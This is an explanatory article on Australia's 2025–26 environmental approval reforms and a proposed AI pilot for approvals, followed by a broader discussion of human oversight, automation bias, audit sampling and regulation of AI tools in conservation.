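A 2020 review found that the law was failing to protect species and habitats, and Parliament passed reforms in late 2025. The reforms took effect in stages, the last starting no later than 1 December 2026, according to the law firm Allens' guide *Federal environmental reform* (2026). A new regulator, the National Environmental Protection Agency (National EPA), opened on 1 July 2026, and the minister made the first four National Environmental Standards on 19 August. The standards cover nationally protected matters, offsets, community engagement, and data, and they apply to decisions once the new approval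 tests start, according to the National EPA's *Next tranche of environment protection reforms and National Environmental Standards* (2026). The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth notes that decision-makers must take the standards into account and that later versions may not weaken protection.

The reforms also let states carry out more assessments for the federal government. Coal and gas projects can't use the new streamlined process, according to Mondaq (2025). The legal charity Environmental Justice Australia points out that the minister gained discretion in some key parts of the law, including the standards.

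### From a pilot to the 2026 budget

In August 2025, an environmental lawyer wrote in The New Daily's *Our precious environment deserves better than an AI tick-and-flick* (2025) that leaked Treasury documents recommended a national AI plan to speed up environmental approvals. The lawyer feared algorithms would decide whether a company could bulldoze a forest. Five days later, in the Australian Treasury's *Action on red tape and approvals to build more homes, more quickly* (2025), two ministers announced a pilot of AI to "simplify and speed-up assessments and approvals". About 26,000 homes were then waiting for a federal environmental decision.

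By April 2026, the mining industry had made its own proposal. In *Minerals Week 2026* (2026), the Minerals Council of Australia requests A$13 million for a three-year pilot of four tools: a coach that helps companies write applications, a quality check before submission, a system that combines map data, and a way to compare risks. Amazon Web Services, which sells computing services, would help deliver the pilot. The council expects the first tool within 12 to 20 weeks and all four within a year.

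Australia's federal budget in May 2026 included A$105.9 million over four years. *$100m Plan to Use AI to Speed up Housing* (Evans, 2026) described this as funding for an AI tool that would guide applicants and share environmental data. The law firm Mallesons says the money is for modernising the government's environmental information, data and digital systems more broadly, partly by using AI. The amount for AI is therefore probably well below A$105.9 million.

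### What the government is building

The clearest official account comes from the Senate hearing, where Declan O'Connor-Cox, the official in charge of regulatory support for the EPBC Act, said that the AI tool would help companies find the right information and prepare referrals. He agreed that the department would not use it to assess companies' documents. People at the National EPA would carry out the assessments and approvals. The department had identified possible uses, run one procurement and received money to develop the pilot further.

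The table compares this plan with the Minerals Council's proposal.

| Step | Who is responsible | AI in the government's pilot | AI in the Minerals Council's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether to refer a project, and writing the referral | The company | A guide to the rules and the information required | A coach and a quality check |
| Assessing the project | Government officers | None | Tools that support the officers |
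| Approving or refusing it | The minister or an official acting for the minister | None | Support, with a person still deciding |

An environment department spokesperson said that assessment officers would always make the decisions and that the department was already testing a proof of concept (Wilson, 2026, *AI to Power Medicines Approvals but Humans Will Still Call the Shots*). This plan does not match the lawyer's fear of algorithms approving projects, and it is narrower than the plan the ministers announced in August 2025.

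The department does use AI on documents elsewhere. The April 2026 version of its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* gives the example of checking that submitted document sets contain all relevant information. This need not contradict O'Connor-Cox, because he was describing one project and the statement covers the whole department. But his promise about the pilot does not rule out the department using AI on an application after it arrives.

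### Mistakes before anyone decides

The department rated the pilot as low risk, which seems reasonable for a program that explains which form to fill in. The risk is higher if people use it to judge whether they need approval, because a company that wrongly decides it doesn't will never send in a referral. No officer then sees the project, so the promise that humans will make every decision gives no protection.

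Suppose 1,000 landholders ask an AI tool whether their plans need approval, and 50 of the plans do. If the tool wrongly reassures one in ten of those 50 landholders, five projects go ahead unassessed. If it also wrongly tells 5 percent of the other 950 to refer their plans, the government receives about 48 needless referrals along with the 45 it should get. A more cautious tool would catch some of those five projects but also produce more needless referrals, which would reduce the time the tool is meant to save.

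O'Connor-Cox raised this kind of problem at the hearing, listing the legal risk that information from the tool might influence companies' decisions. He said the department was consulting its lawyers. Senator Larissa Waters replied that companies already wrongly decide not to refer projects. The department's experience with farmers shows how many cases end at this stage. After the reforms narrowed an exemption for clearing regrowth, 248 people phoned the department. Officials knew of about six meetings to discuss a possible referral in Queensland and expected two or three referrals. Most callers may well have been right not to refer, but the calls gave them no formal clearance, and they remain liable if they were wrong.

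The government would have to find such mistakes afterwards. Its officials had received 227 allegations of illegal land clearing in the financial year up to 1 May 2026 and had 107 open cases. If a tool keeps a record of each question and answer, inspectors could sample the cases in which it told people that approval was probably unnecessary. They could then estimate how many landholders were wrongly reassured, which they can't do from the referrals alone.

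### The case for using AI

According to the Minerals Council, the average decision on a resources project took 2.3 years in 2019 and 3.8 years in 2025. The council estimates that a 12-month delay to all new mining projects would cost the economy A$51 billion. Delay can also harm nature, because the backlog includes more than 5,000 kilometres of transmission lines, and Australia needs new lines to connect wind and solar farms.

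Supporters blame much of the delay on paperwork. Companies send incomplete applications, officers ask for more information, and the exchange repeats. A program that flags a missing bird survey before the company applies could save both sides months. The Minerals Council also complains that officers attach inconsistent conditions to similar projects, and the Housing Industry Association (HIA, 2026) expects better data and AI to make decisions faster, clearer and more consistent.

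AI can also find forgotten evidence in past applications, which contain thousands of surveys, often in files that are hard to search. According to the Minerals Council, British Columbia, a Canadian province with many mines, has an AI library that extracts permit conditions from old documents and checks them. Such a library could help Australian inspectors at Lee Point in Darwin, where a developer may not resume clearing until the government accepts its plan for the Gouldian finch. The law professor Nic Suzor told Wilson that opening up and indexing data scattered across departments offers the greatest benefit and the least risk.

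AI could also help residents. *Approved*, a report by the economic research body CEDA in partnership with the software company TechnologyOne, argues that new technology is changing how the public can understand a project's effects. A program that finds the pages on groundwater would help a resident who has one evening to object to a mine.

These benefits are plausible, but the published figures measure the delay, not how much of it AI would remove. If officers' work on documents takes a fifth of the 3.8 years and AI halves it, the total falls by 10 percent, to 3.4 years. If incomplete applications cause another fifth and a quality check removes half of that, the total falls to about 3 years. The remaining time would include seasons of fieldwork, negotiations and the company's own pauses. According to Wilson, Britain's medicines regulator cut its approval times for clinical trials from 91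 days to 41 with a process that included AI, but clinical trials are far more standardised than mines in cockatoo habitat.

Many supporters also have a stake in the result. Miners and builders want quicker approvals, and technology companies want to sell the systems. A government could test the claim cheaply by running the quality check on old applications and counting how many of the officers' later requests for information it would have prevented.

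### The Biodiversity Council's four objections

In April 2026, the Biodiversity Council, a group of experts from 11 Australian universities, responded to the mining industry with *Robodebt for the environment*. The Council accepts that AI could help with simple tasks, including first drafts, but argues that assessment decisions under the EPBC Act cannot be automated.

Lis Ashby, the council's policy lead, argues that the EPBC Act and the draft standards are vague and leave the minister broad discretion. People already struggle to apply such rules, and she expects software to do worse. The University of Melbourne's *EPBC Act reforms short submission* criticises wording such as "the minister is satisfied" for the same reason. By contrast, South Australia is trialling a program that checks architects' drawings against set criteria, according to ANU's *Those pushing AI as a quick fix to Australia’s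 housing crisis*. Software can measure whether a drawing meets a criterion such as a height limit for walls, and anyone can check the result.

Language models can interpret vague wording better than older software, so they can still produce an answer, but that answer is hard to test. If five experienced officers split three to two on whether an impact is acceptable, a model's agreement with the majority doesn't show that it is right. The minister has made four standards since the council wrote, so this objection now depends partly on how precise the final versions are and how much discretion they leave.

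The ecologist David Lindenmayer, a member of the council, reports that a third of Australia's threatened species have never been monitored and that most of the others have poor or patchy data. Assessors fill these gaps by asking experts about unpublished findings, and they know to distrust an old survey if the site has since burned. Lindenmayer also asks how AI would consult Aboriginal Elders about important cultural sites.

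Suppose a rare orchid grows at 10 of 100 proposed building sites, and public databases record it at only four. A tool that treats "no record" as "no orchid" would miss the other six. An assessor who phones a botanist with unpublished records from four more sites would miss only two. The tool could still be useful if it reported that nobody had surveyed a site, because the assessor would then know whom to phone. In *Robodebt for the environment* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), Lindenmayer himself lists finding gaps in documents among the suitable uses of AI.

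Searching wildlife records isn't always enough to tell whether a population lives at a site. In October 2025, somebody reported a koala in a woodland near Canberra where the local government planned to build houses. Seven months later, an official told the Senate that she didn't know whether other koalas lived there, and that the local government was looking into it. The koala might have wandered in alone, or it might be the only one seen from a population living there. To find out, people, and possibly dogs, would have to search the woodland.

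Past approvals are poor training material. The biologist Hugh Possingham, another council member, argues that developers would have to train AI on 20 years of decisions under a law that failed to protect the environment. Lindenmayer adds that automation would entrench and speed up those failings. A model trained to predict approvals learns what officials decided, and the files rarely record what happened to the species afterwards. If officials approved 95 of 100 projects in a parrot's habitat, the model's output would favour approving the next one, even if the parrot had declined throughout.

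This objection applies most strongly to a model that recommends an outcome. It applies less to a program that only retrieves documents, since an old survey of parrots can be accurate even if the decision based on it was bad. The Minerals Council's risk-comparison tool could be either kind. If it showed an officer how regulators had treated similar projects, past decisions would influence the new one even if no model had been trained on them. Pairing each old approval with a later survey would give officers a better comparison.

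**Officers may approve AI drafts without checking them properly.** Possingham says a trained officer must review every AI draft thoroughly, and that only people who can complete an assessment themselves can challenge one. An agency that uses AI for all its drafting may have few such people left after ten years, because new officers will never have written an assessment.

Time pressure makes the problem worse. An officer who spends two minutes a page needs 100 hours to read a 3,000-page application. If managers allow 20 hours because the draft is already written, the officer can check what the draft contains but can't find what it leaves out. The language models that summarised conservation evidence made omissions of this kind. Nobody has published measurements of how EPBC officers treat AI drafts, so this objection rests on experience with people working with machines in other fields.

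### How far the Robodebt comparison holds

The council's title refers to a government scheme that, from 2015 to 2019, wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of being overpaid. A program that used no machine learning took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

For example, a student might have earned A$26,000 in six months, then received benefits for the next six and truthfully reported no income. The program averaged her earnings over the year to A$1,000 a fortnight and treated her as having failed to report that amount in every fortnight on benefits. She then had to prove this wrong, perhaps with payslips from years before. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for such a debt.

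The comparison with robodebt fails most obviously because robodebt sent out demands without an officer checking each one, while the government's approvals tool doesn't issue approvals. The scale also differs, as the department's special housing team approved 34 developments between August 2025 and May 2026, few enough for a person to study each one. Tania Constable, the head of the Minerals Council, called the comparison "disappointing" in Guardian Australia's *Using AI to speed up Australia’s environmental approvals risks ‘robodebt-style’ failures*, and said her proposal would support human decisions.

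The comparison with Robodebt holds better on other points. Robodebt had no data on which fortnights people had worked, but it treated that missing information as evidence. A tool that treats an unsurveyed forest as empty of wildlife would make the same mistake. Ministers also counted on savings from Robodebt before anyone knew whether it worked. The 2026 budget forecasts that its approval reforms as a whole will save up to A$6.9 billion a year in regulatory costs, which could make it hard for an official to report that the AI tool is giving bad advice.

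In one respect, a faulty approvals tool would be harder to correct than Robodebt, because the species it harmed couldn't report the error. People who received a false debt knew their own income and could complain, and some of them went to court. Ecologists might notice several years later that a population had disappeared, but by then they couldn't easily trace the loss to a sentence in an assessment. A small number of bad approvals could therefore go undetected for longer than thousands of false debts did.

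### Clearer rules and more assessors

The council would speed up assessments by setting explicit rules and hiring people. Possingham said he would spend the A$13 million on assessors. If each cost A$150,000 a year, including overheads, the money would pay for about 29 assessors for three years. Brendan Sydes of the Australian Conservation Foundation, a campaign group, wants the government to fill the gaps in data on threatened species.

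The government's results support the case for more staff. In August 2025 it set up a team to assess 26,000 homes by July 2026. By 25 May the team had approved 35,675 homes, while the AI tool for applicants was still a proof of concept. More staff time and higher priority appear to have cleared much of the backlog without the tool. The minister's count doesn't measure the quality of the assessments, and other applications may have waited longer while the team worked on housing.

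Explicit rules would help officers, companies and software. A company can check a rule such as "Do not clear trees within 100 metres of a known cockatoo nest" on a map before it buys the land. But such a rule also protects a poor site as strictly as a vital one. The officials who refused to promise one new tree for each tree cut down had a good reason, since 50 trees in one place can matter far more than 50 in another. A reasonable compromise is to set clear limits in rules and leave the remaining cases to people. Explicit rules also depend on data, so the cockatoo rule would not protect nests that nobody has found.

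The two approaches can work together, as Ashby acknowledges when she says that clear rules matter for any future use of AI. But they compete for money. A quality check that saves each officer a day a week would be worth more to an agency with 100 officers than to one with 20.

### What Australian courts might accept

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a government needs explicit authority in legislation to use AI in environmental decisions. Australia's Parliament has given officials explicit authority to arrange for a computer to make certain decisions in some fields, such as welfare and migration. In the 2018 tax case *Pintarich*, a majority of the Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no officer had gone through the mental process of reaching one. An approval that an official signed without considering it could face a similar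 challenge.

Courts have also overturned EPBC approvals because a minister did not properly consider a required document. In 2015 the Federal Court set aside the approval of the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland after the minister accepted that he had not properly considered official advice on two threatened reptiles, the yakka skink and the ornamental snake. He approved the mine again two months later. A program that checks whether all the required advice is in the file could have prevented this error, but it couldn't have ensured that the minister considered the advice, as the law requires.

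Invented material would be another ground for a challenge. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report on welfare, prepared partly with a language model. An academic had found references to works that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt. Consultants also write most of the documents in an environmental application, and they will use other AI tools besides the government's.

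The federal promise that officers will make the decisions may also not cover assessments done by states. Western Australia's government has committed to an agreement to carry out federal assessments, and the federal government is negotiating with other states. New South Wales already uses AI to review applications for major developments, according to the Minerals Council, and requires its agencies to follow its own AI assessment framework. The federal government could write its conditions on AI into each agreement.

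### The Interior Department and PermitAI

The National Environmental Policy Act, the main American law on environmental reviews, requires federal agencies to study a project's likely effects before they approve it. Unlike the EPBC Act, it doesn't let an agency refuse a project for harming nature. The Endangered Species Act, however, bars agencies from actions likely to jeopardise a listed species. An AI error in an American review could therefore mislead the public about a project, hide a breach of the Endangered Species Act, or both.

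The Interior Department manages large areas of public land and includes the Fish and Wildlife Service, which looks after most listed species. Its order on AI requires a "human in the loop". The phrase does not specify how much the person approving an output must read, so that depends largely on the time available. In April 2025 the department introduced emergency procedures for energy projects that allow about 14 days for an environmental assessment and about 28 for a longer environmental impact statement. An officer who needs 100 hours to read the documents would spend well over half the working hours in 28 days doing so, before checking any claims or consulting a biologist.

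The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, developed PermitAI. The Minerals Council, which cites PermitAI as a model for Australia, describes it as a set of tools, still in testing, that search earlier reviews and help draft documents. The council says the tools improve data and search and simplify the handling of public comments, but its release gives no error rates or time savings.

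A research team led by Hung Phan, which included staff from the laboratory, tested five language models in 2024 on questions about impact statements. The models answered more accurately when a search program gave them the relevant passages than when they received the whole document. They did better on questions with a definite answer, such as yes or no, than on open-ended questions or those that required solving a problem. The models are now old, but the results suggest that officers should use AI to find evidence they can quickly check, such as the page with a tortoise survey, and judge for themselves whether the tortoises will survive.

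Using AI to sort public comments can save weeks when thousands of people send the same letter, but it can also obscure important details. Suppose 5,000 comments arrive on a solar farm, and one is from a botanist who has found an unrecorded plant on the site. If the program puts that comment in a group of 400 labelled "concern about plants" and the officer reads only a summary of the group, the agency may miss the most useful fact in the file. Officers could guard against this by reading every comment that mentions a specific place, species or date, which a program can easily find.

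Past American reviews, like Australia's past approvals, record what agencies predicted but seldom what happened. An AI draft based on them may repeat a stock claim, such as that animals will move to nearby habitat, without evidence that animals at earlier sites did so.

Opponents of a project can ask a court to overturn its environmental review, and an invented study or a missing species would give them an argument. But in May 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a railway in Utah, that judges should defer substantially to agencies over what a review covers and how detailed it is. Courts are therefore less likely than before to send a review back because an AI draft left something out and the official missed it.

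## How much human oversight should remain

The US Interior Department's order on AI requires a human in the loop, and Australia's government promises that officers will make every approval decision. Both safeguards work only if the person notices when the AI is wrong.

### Four positions on control

The most cautious position is that AI may sort and draft, but people make every judgement. The best reason is that databases leave out much of what matters about a place. allAfrica's *AI in Nature Conservation* (2026), by five researchers who took part in a South African horizon scan, points out that an ecologist who talks to residents may learn that farmers plan to expand. A program that reads only digital records would miss this. But the AI's sorting and drafting would still determine much of the outcome, because people may never reach the bottom of a ranked list or notice what a draft leaves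 out.

Others would let AI recommend decisions as long as a person approves each one. A community that loses a forest can then ask that person for reasons, and a court can examine them. The person can also reject an output that ignores something obvious, such as last month's fire. But approval takes time. In the Californian trial, IdentiFlight issued at least 17 stop orders a day, and nobody could have considered each one before the bird arrived.

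A system could instead act alone within limits that people set beforehand, provided its errors are small and reversible, such as stopping a turbine briefly for a raven. People would exercise their judgement when choosing the limits, much as governments do when they agree on a harvest rule. However, a machine can repeat a small error thousands of times. The Californian orders totalled about 30 hours a month, so a manager could set an alarm at 60 hours and look for a fault whenever it goes off.

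People who hold the last position doubt the value of human review because, without AI, people have made many decisions that were bad for nature. In 1989 Canada's government set the cod limit at nearly twice the catch its scientists had calculated. They argue that anyone who wants a person to approve decisions should show that the person improves them. That is a fair demand, but a machine given the inflated cod estimates of the mid-1980s would have done no better. The 1989 decision is a better argument for making ministers explain publicly why they override advice.

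### What reviewers do when the machine is wrong

Researchers first described automation bias, the readiness to accept a machine's output, in aviation, but some of the clearest measurements of it come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

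| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers missed more than half of the errors, and they also rejected some good advice. If a system is wrong about 50 of 1,000 mammograms, readers with the same success rates would correct 23 of those and give a wrong rating to 168 of the other 950. The system alone would be right 950 times, but with their review only about 805 ratings would be right. At these rates, their review improves the result only if the system is wrong more than 28 percent of the time. This assumes that readers behave the same way however often the system errs, which is doubtful, since people who rarely see a mistake may check less.

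Telling people to be careful doesn't reliably stop them from relying too much on AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Changing the order of work may help more. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of several defendants with help from an AI that gave wrong assessments. Those who saw the assessment first judged less accurately than those who had to record their own judgement before seeing it. The participants were members of the public, not officials, but an agency could easily copy the method by asking an officer to write down a view of a project before opening the AI's draft.

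### Twenty-one people check the same bats

*Operator bias in software-aided bat call identification* (Fritsch and Bruckner, 2014) reports a related test in which 21 volunteers, with 1 to 26 years' experience of bat work, each checked the same software identifications of bat calls. The recordings came from one night at each of 12 sites in eastern Austria, and the volunteers also received maps, photographs and temperature records.

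The most experienced group accepted a median of 43 percent of the species on the software's lists, compared with 71 percent for the intermediate group. The least experienced group varied most, with some people listing one to three species per site and others up to 11. Checking all 12 sites took one person less than two hours and another nearly eleven, and time spent was unrelated to experience.

If the software lists ten bat species in a wood, an expert reviewer might accept four of them, and a colleague with a few years' practice might accept seven. An agency that changed its reviewer between two surveys could report that the wood had lost or gained three species when the bats hadn't changed.

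Fritsch and Bruckner conclude that expert checking removed false detections and is indispensable. That is plausible, because the experts rejected so many detections. But nobody knew which bats had been at the sites, so the study measures how far reviewers disagreed, not who was right. It also had no group working without the software, so it can't show how much the software's list influenced the experts.

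### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

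On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as an officer does when approving or refusing a project. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. Where people were better alone, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over their own performance. Where the AI was better alone, adding people produced a loss of 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments, which used AI of the same accuracy, show the contrast:

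| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine. An agency could therefore test whether its staff identify local animals better than the classifier does before it decides who checks what. If they do, their review should help. If the classifier is better, sending staff every image could make the records worse, and their time might do more good on species the classifier confuses.

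The experiments are a limited guide to conservation. Many used crowdworkers or students, and the AI systems are now old. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI different parts of a task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

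Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) challenged this pessimistic result in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the 74 gave participants the correct answer after each case.

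Studies with this feedback had an average *g* of 0.12 against the better of people or AI, while those without it had −0.17. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with a *g* of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may simply make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who never learns that it was wrong. The evidence is tentative, because both positive effects could be zero and no study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways.

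People who make conservation decisions often get slow feedback or none. Someone who labels camera-trap images can compare them with an expert's labels the same afternoon, but an officer who approves a housing estate may never hear what happened to the parrots living there. One remedy is to mix old cases with known outcomes into the officer's work and reveal the outcomes afterwards. Adding deliberate mistakes to some of the AI drafts for these cases would also measure how many errors the officer catches, just as hiding imitation snares measures how many a patrol finds.

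### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers need skills that come from doing the work themselves. The intermediate group in the Austrian study had analysed bat calls from 200 to 400 nights, yet they still accepted far more of the software's list than the most experienced group did. If software takes over the analysis, new staff may never get even that much practice.

People may also learn less from the work that remains. In the earlier forest-cat example, someone who checks only the images the classifier labels "cat" never sees the five cats it missed, perhaps because they were half hidden or facing away, and so gets no practice at recognising such cats.

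People who work with a faulty AI system can pick up its errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers classified images with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. When the researchers removed the AI, the volunteers kept making that mistake and extended it to ambiguous images. An agency that finds a fault in its classifier may therefore need to retrain its staff as well as the program.

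A model trained on city recordings might report pigeons everywhere in a nature reserve, and someone has to know the reserve's birds to see the mistake. According to allAfrica, knowledge of how to tell species apart is declining, and more severely in biodiversity-rich, low-income African countries. Ammar and colleagues also warn that people may drop expert judgement because a model is convenient, even when the model isn't better.

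Agencies can protect these skills by having officers do some assessments without AI. If each officer does one in ten this way, the agency loses some of the time AI saves but keeps staff who can challenge an AI draft. These assessments also show how well officers do on their own, which an agency needs to know to tell whether AI improves officers' work and whether officers improve AI drafts.

### How many decisions to check

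When a system makes more decisions than people can review, an agency can check a random sample. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one error is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 5 percent of decisions wrong, each check has a 95 percent chance of landing on a correct one. The chance that 60 checks in a row all do so is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 percent. Sixty checks therefore have a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. The number rises steeply for rarer errors:

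| Share of decisions with the error | Checks needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing three by the error rate gives roughly the number of checks an auditor needs to be fairly confident of finding at least one error. Conversely, an auditor who finds no errors in 60 checks can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 5 percent. Three errors in 60 checks would suggest a rate of 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent.

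These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every error. If automation bias leads the auditor to miss half of them, 60 checks have only a 78 percent chance of finding at least one, and it takes 119 checks to get back to 95 percent. Auditors should therefore judge each case before they see the system's answer.

Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare, serious errors. Suppose a system handles 1,000 clearing applications in a year and one wrong answer would destroy a frog's last breeding pond. Checking 60 applications at random gives a 6 percent chance of including that one, and raising the chance to 95 percent would take 950 checks. If 40 of the applications are near known threatened species, officers could assess all 40 in full and sample 60 of the others. Those 100 checks would be certain to include the application affecting the pond if it is among the 40.

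The AI system being audited shouldn't choose which cases get a full assessment, because it might class an unsurveyed forest as low-risk, and a sample of the low-risk cases would probably miss it. People should set the criteria and send every unsurveyed site for full assessment. This largely resolves the dispute over whether a person must approve each decision. An agency can require approval where an error would be permanent, and use audits where errors are small and reversible.

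### The British Bat Survey's checks

The British Bat Survey already combines automatic detection with expert review, and Ammar and colleagues present it as an example of responsible practice. Their description isn't independent, because one co-author works for the Bat Conservation Trust, the charity that runs the survey. The trust starts by asking how bat populations are changing, then calculates how much recording it needs to find out.

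Experts concentrate on rare species and those that are hard to tell apart, and their corrected identifications go back into the program's training data. Annual peer-reviewed reports describe the methods and any changes, so a reader can check whether a new version of the software might explain a sudden rise in one species. The survey's detections do not trigger enforcement, which limits the harm from a single mistake.

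Experts who review only uncertain calls won't find mistakes the program makes with high confidence, so they should also check a random sample of confident ones. The trust keeps only some of the audio to save money and energy, but nobody can recheck a deleted recording. Ammar and colleagues recommend that operators document what they discard when devices process data in the field. Keeping a small random sample of recordings, whether or not the program found a bat in them, would make later audits possible. Ammar and colleagues don't report how many errors the experts catch, and the Austrian results suggest this could depend heavily on who does the checking.

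### Four principles for keeping control

Ammar and colleagues think agencies should set performance thresholds in advance, ideally with the people who will use the output. An agency that sets them after paying for a classifier may accept whatever accuracy the classifier achieves. Ammar and colleagues also separate the threshold for detecting something from the threshold for acting on it. For example, a camera might record every possible poacher, while rangers respond only after someone has confirmed the image. Developers should retest a model before using it in a new place and warn users who apply it outside the conditions it was tested in.

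Responsibility is harder to settle. The paper divides it among researchers, conservation charities, government agencies, funders, journals and policymakers. For instance, researchers validate and document a model, charities monitor its use and government agencies enforce the rules. This covers the whole system, but each group could blame another when a wrong output harms a species. An agency should also name one official for each use of a model, with the authority to switch it off. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the U.S. Geological Survey*, from the US Interior Department's science agency, similarly calls for human responsibility for all AI outputs and for controls in proportion to the risk.

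Ammar and colleagues ask for audit records of each model's design, training data and version. An outside auditor should have access to these records even when the developer can't publish everything.

Ammar and colleagues' last principle gives communities authority over data about their land. Many researchers follow the FAIR rules, which make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Ammar and colleagues would add the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Communities would give consent at each stage, from collection to reuse, and labels on the data would state the communities' conditions.

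The bat survey hardly tests this principle, though it gets permission from volunteers and landowners and filters out much human speech. The Nigerian hunters who carry GPS devices for research would be a harder case. If they had real authority, they could refuse to give rangers their tracks, even if the tracks would help save animals.

### What IUCN has decided

Chris Sandbrook, a Cambridge professor, noticed that none of the draft resolutions for IUCN's World Conservation Congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025 dealt with AI. He worked with member organisations on a late motion, led by the Wildlife Trust of India and Exploralis Tunisia, according to the Conservation Research Institute's *AI and conservation resolution adopted at the IUCN World Conservation Congress*. IUCN's members approved it as motion 143 on 14 October (IUCN, *6th Sitting vote results*, 2025), and it became Resolution 8.140.

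The resolution calls on IUCN's Council and director general to convene a working group, including Indigenous organisations and independent technical experts, to write a policy on AI and conservation and guidelines for the "ethically and ecologically responsible" design, use and governance of AI. IUCN's members would review the drafts before the Council adopts them. The resolution also includes concerns about biased algorithms, control of data, energy and water use, and fraudulent material, and recommends a training programme. It doesn't specify which decisions need a person's approval, so the policy will have to.

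Progress has been slow. In April 2026 the Council approved the start of the work, and a task force was to recommend the next steps by the Council's meeting in Xiamen, China, in early November. The plan in IUCN (2026) includes a citizens' assembly, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate, until mid-2027. Three drafts of the policy and two rounds of review by members would then take until mid-2029, although the resolution asked for adoption "as soon as possible". Wide consultation justifies taking time, but agencies will choose many AI tools before the policy exists. IUCN could publish interim advice on audits and thresholds, which agencies can use with almost any model.

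### The EU AI Act and conservation

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest general requirements for "high-risk" systems. These must allow effective human oversight, and the people overseeing them must be able to remain aware of automation bias. *High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The system can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices. Or it can serve one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III.

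*AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Conservation isn't among them, so programs that choose reserves, identify animals or predict extinction risk are not high-risk merely because a species depends on the result.

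Some conservation systems could still qualify because of their effects on people. A map that predicts where rangers will find snares probably falls outside the law-enforcement category, which concerns assessing individuals, but a program that rated how likely a named villager was to poach could fall inside it. A camera that stops a wind turbine when eagles approach probably isn't a safety component under the Act, because its failure endangers birds, not people or property.

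Ammar and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as a law that already requires safety, rights protection and transparency, but it requires much less of most conservation tools than that suggests. This follows from the law's purpose, which the European Union describes as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. *EU AI Act and the Food System* criticises the Act's inattention to biodiversity and animal welfare. The Act treats nature mostly as something AI will benefit. Tech Policy Press' *Hope* points out that the Act's opening text lists conservation among AI's benefits, and that regulators may let a system skip some obligations for exceptional reasons of environmental protection.

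The high-risk rules for the eight areas apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission says the list can be reviewed without rewriting the whole Act, but the current criteria for adding a use concern harm to people. Until lawmakers change those criteria, an agency that wants a person to check an AI's advice about a rare frog will have to write that requirement into its own rules or contracts.
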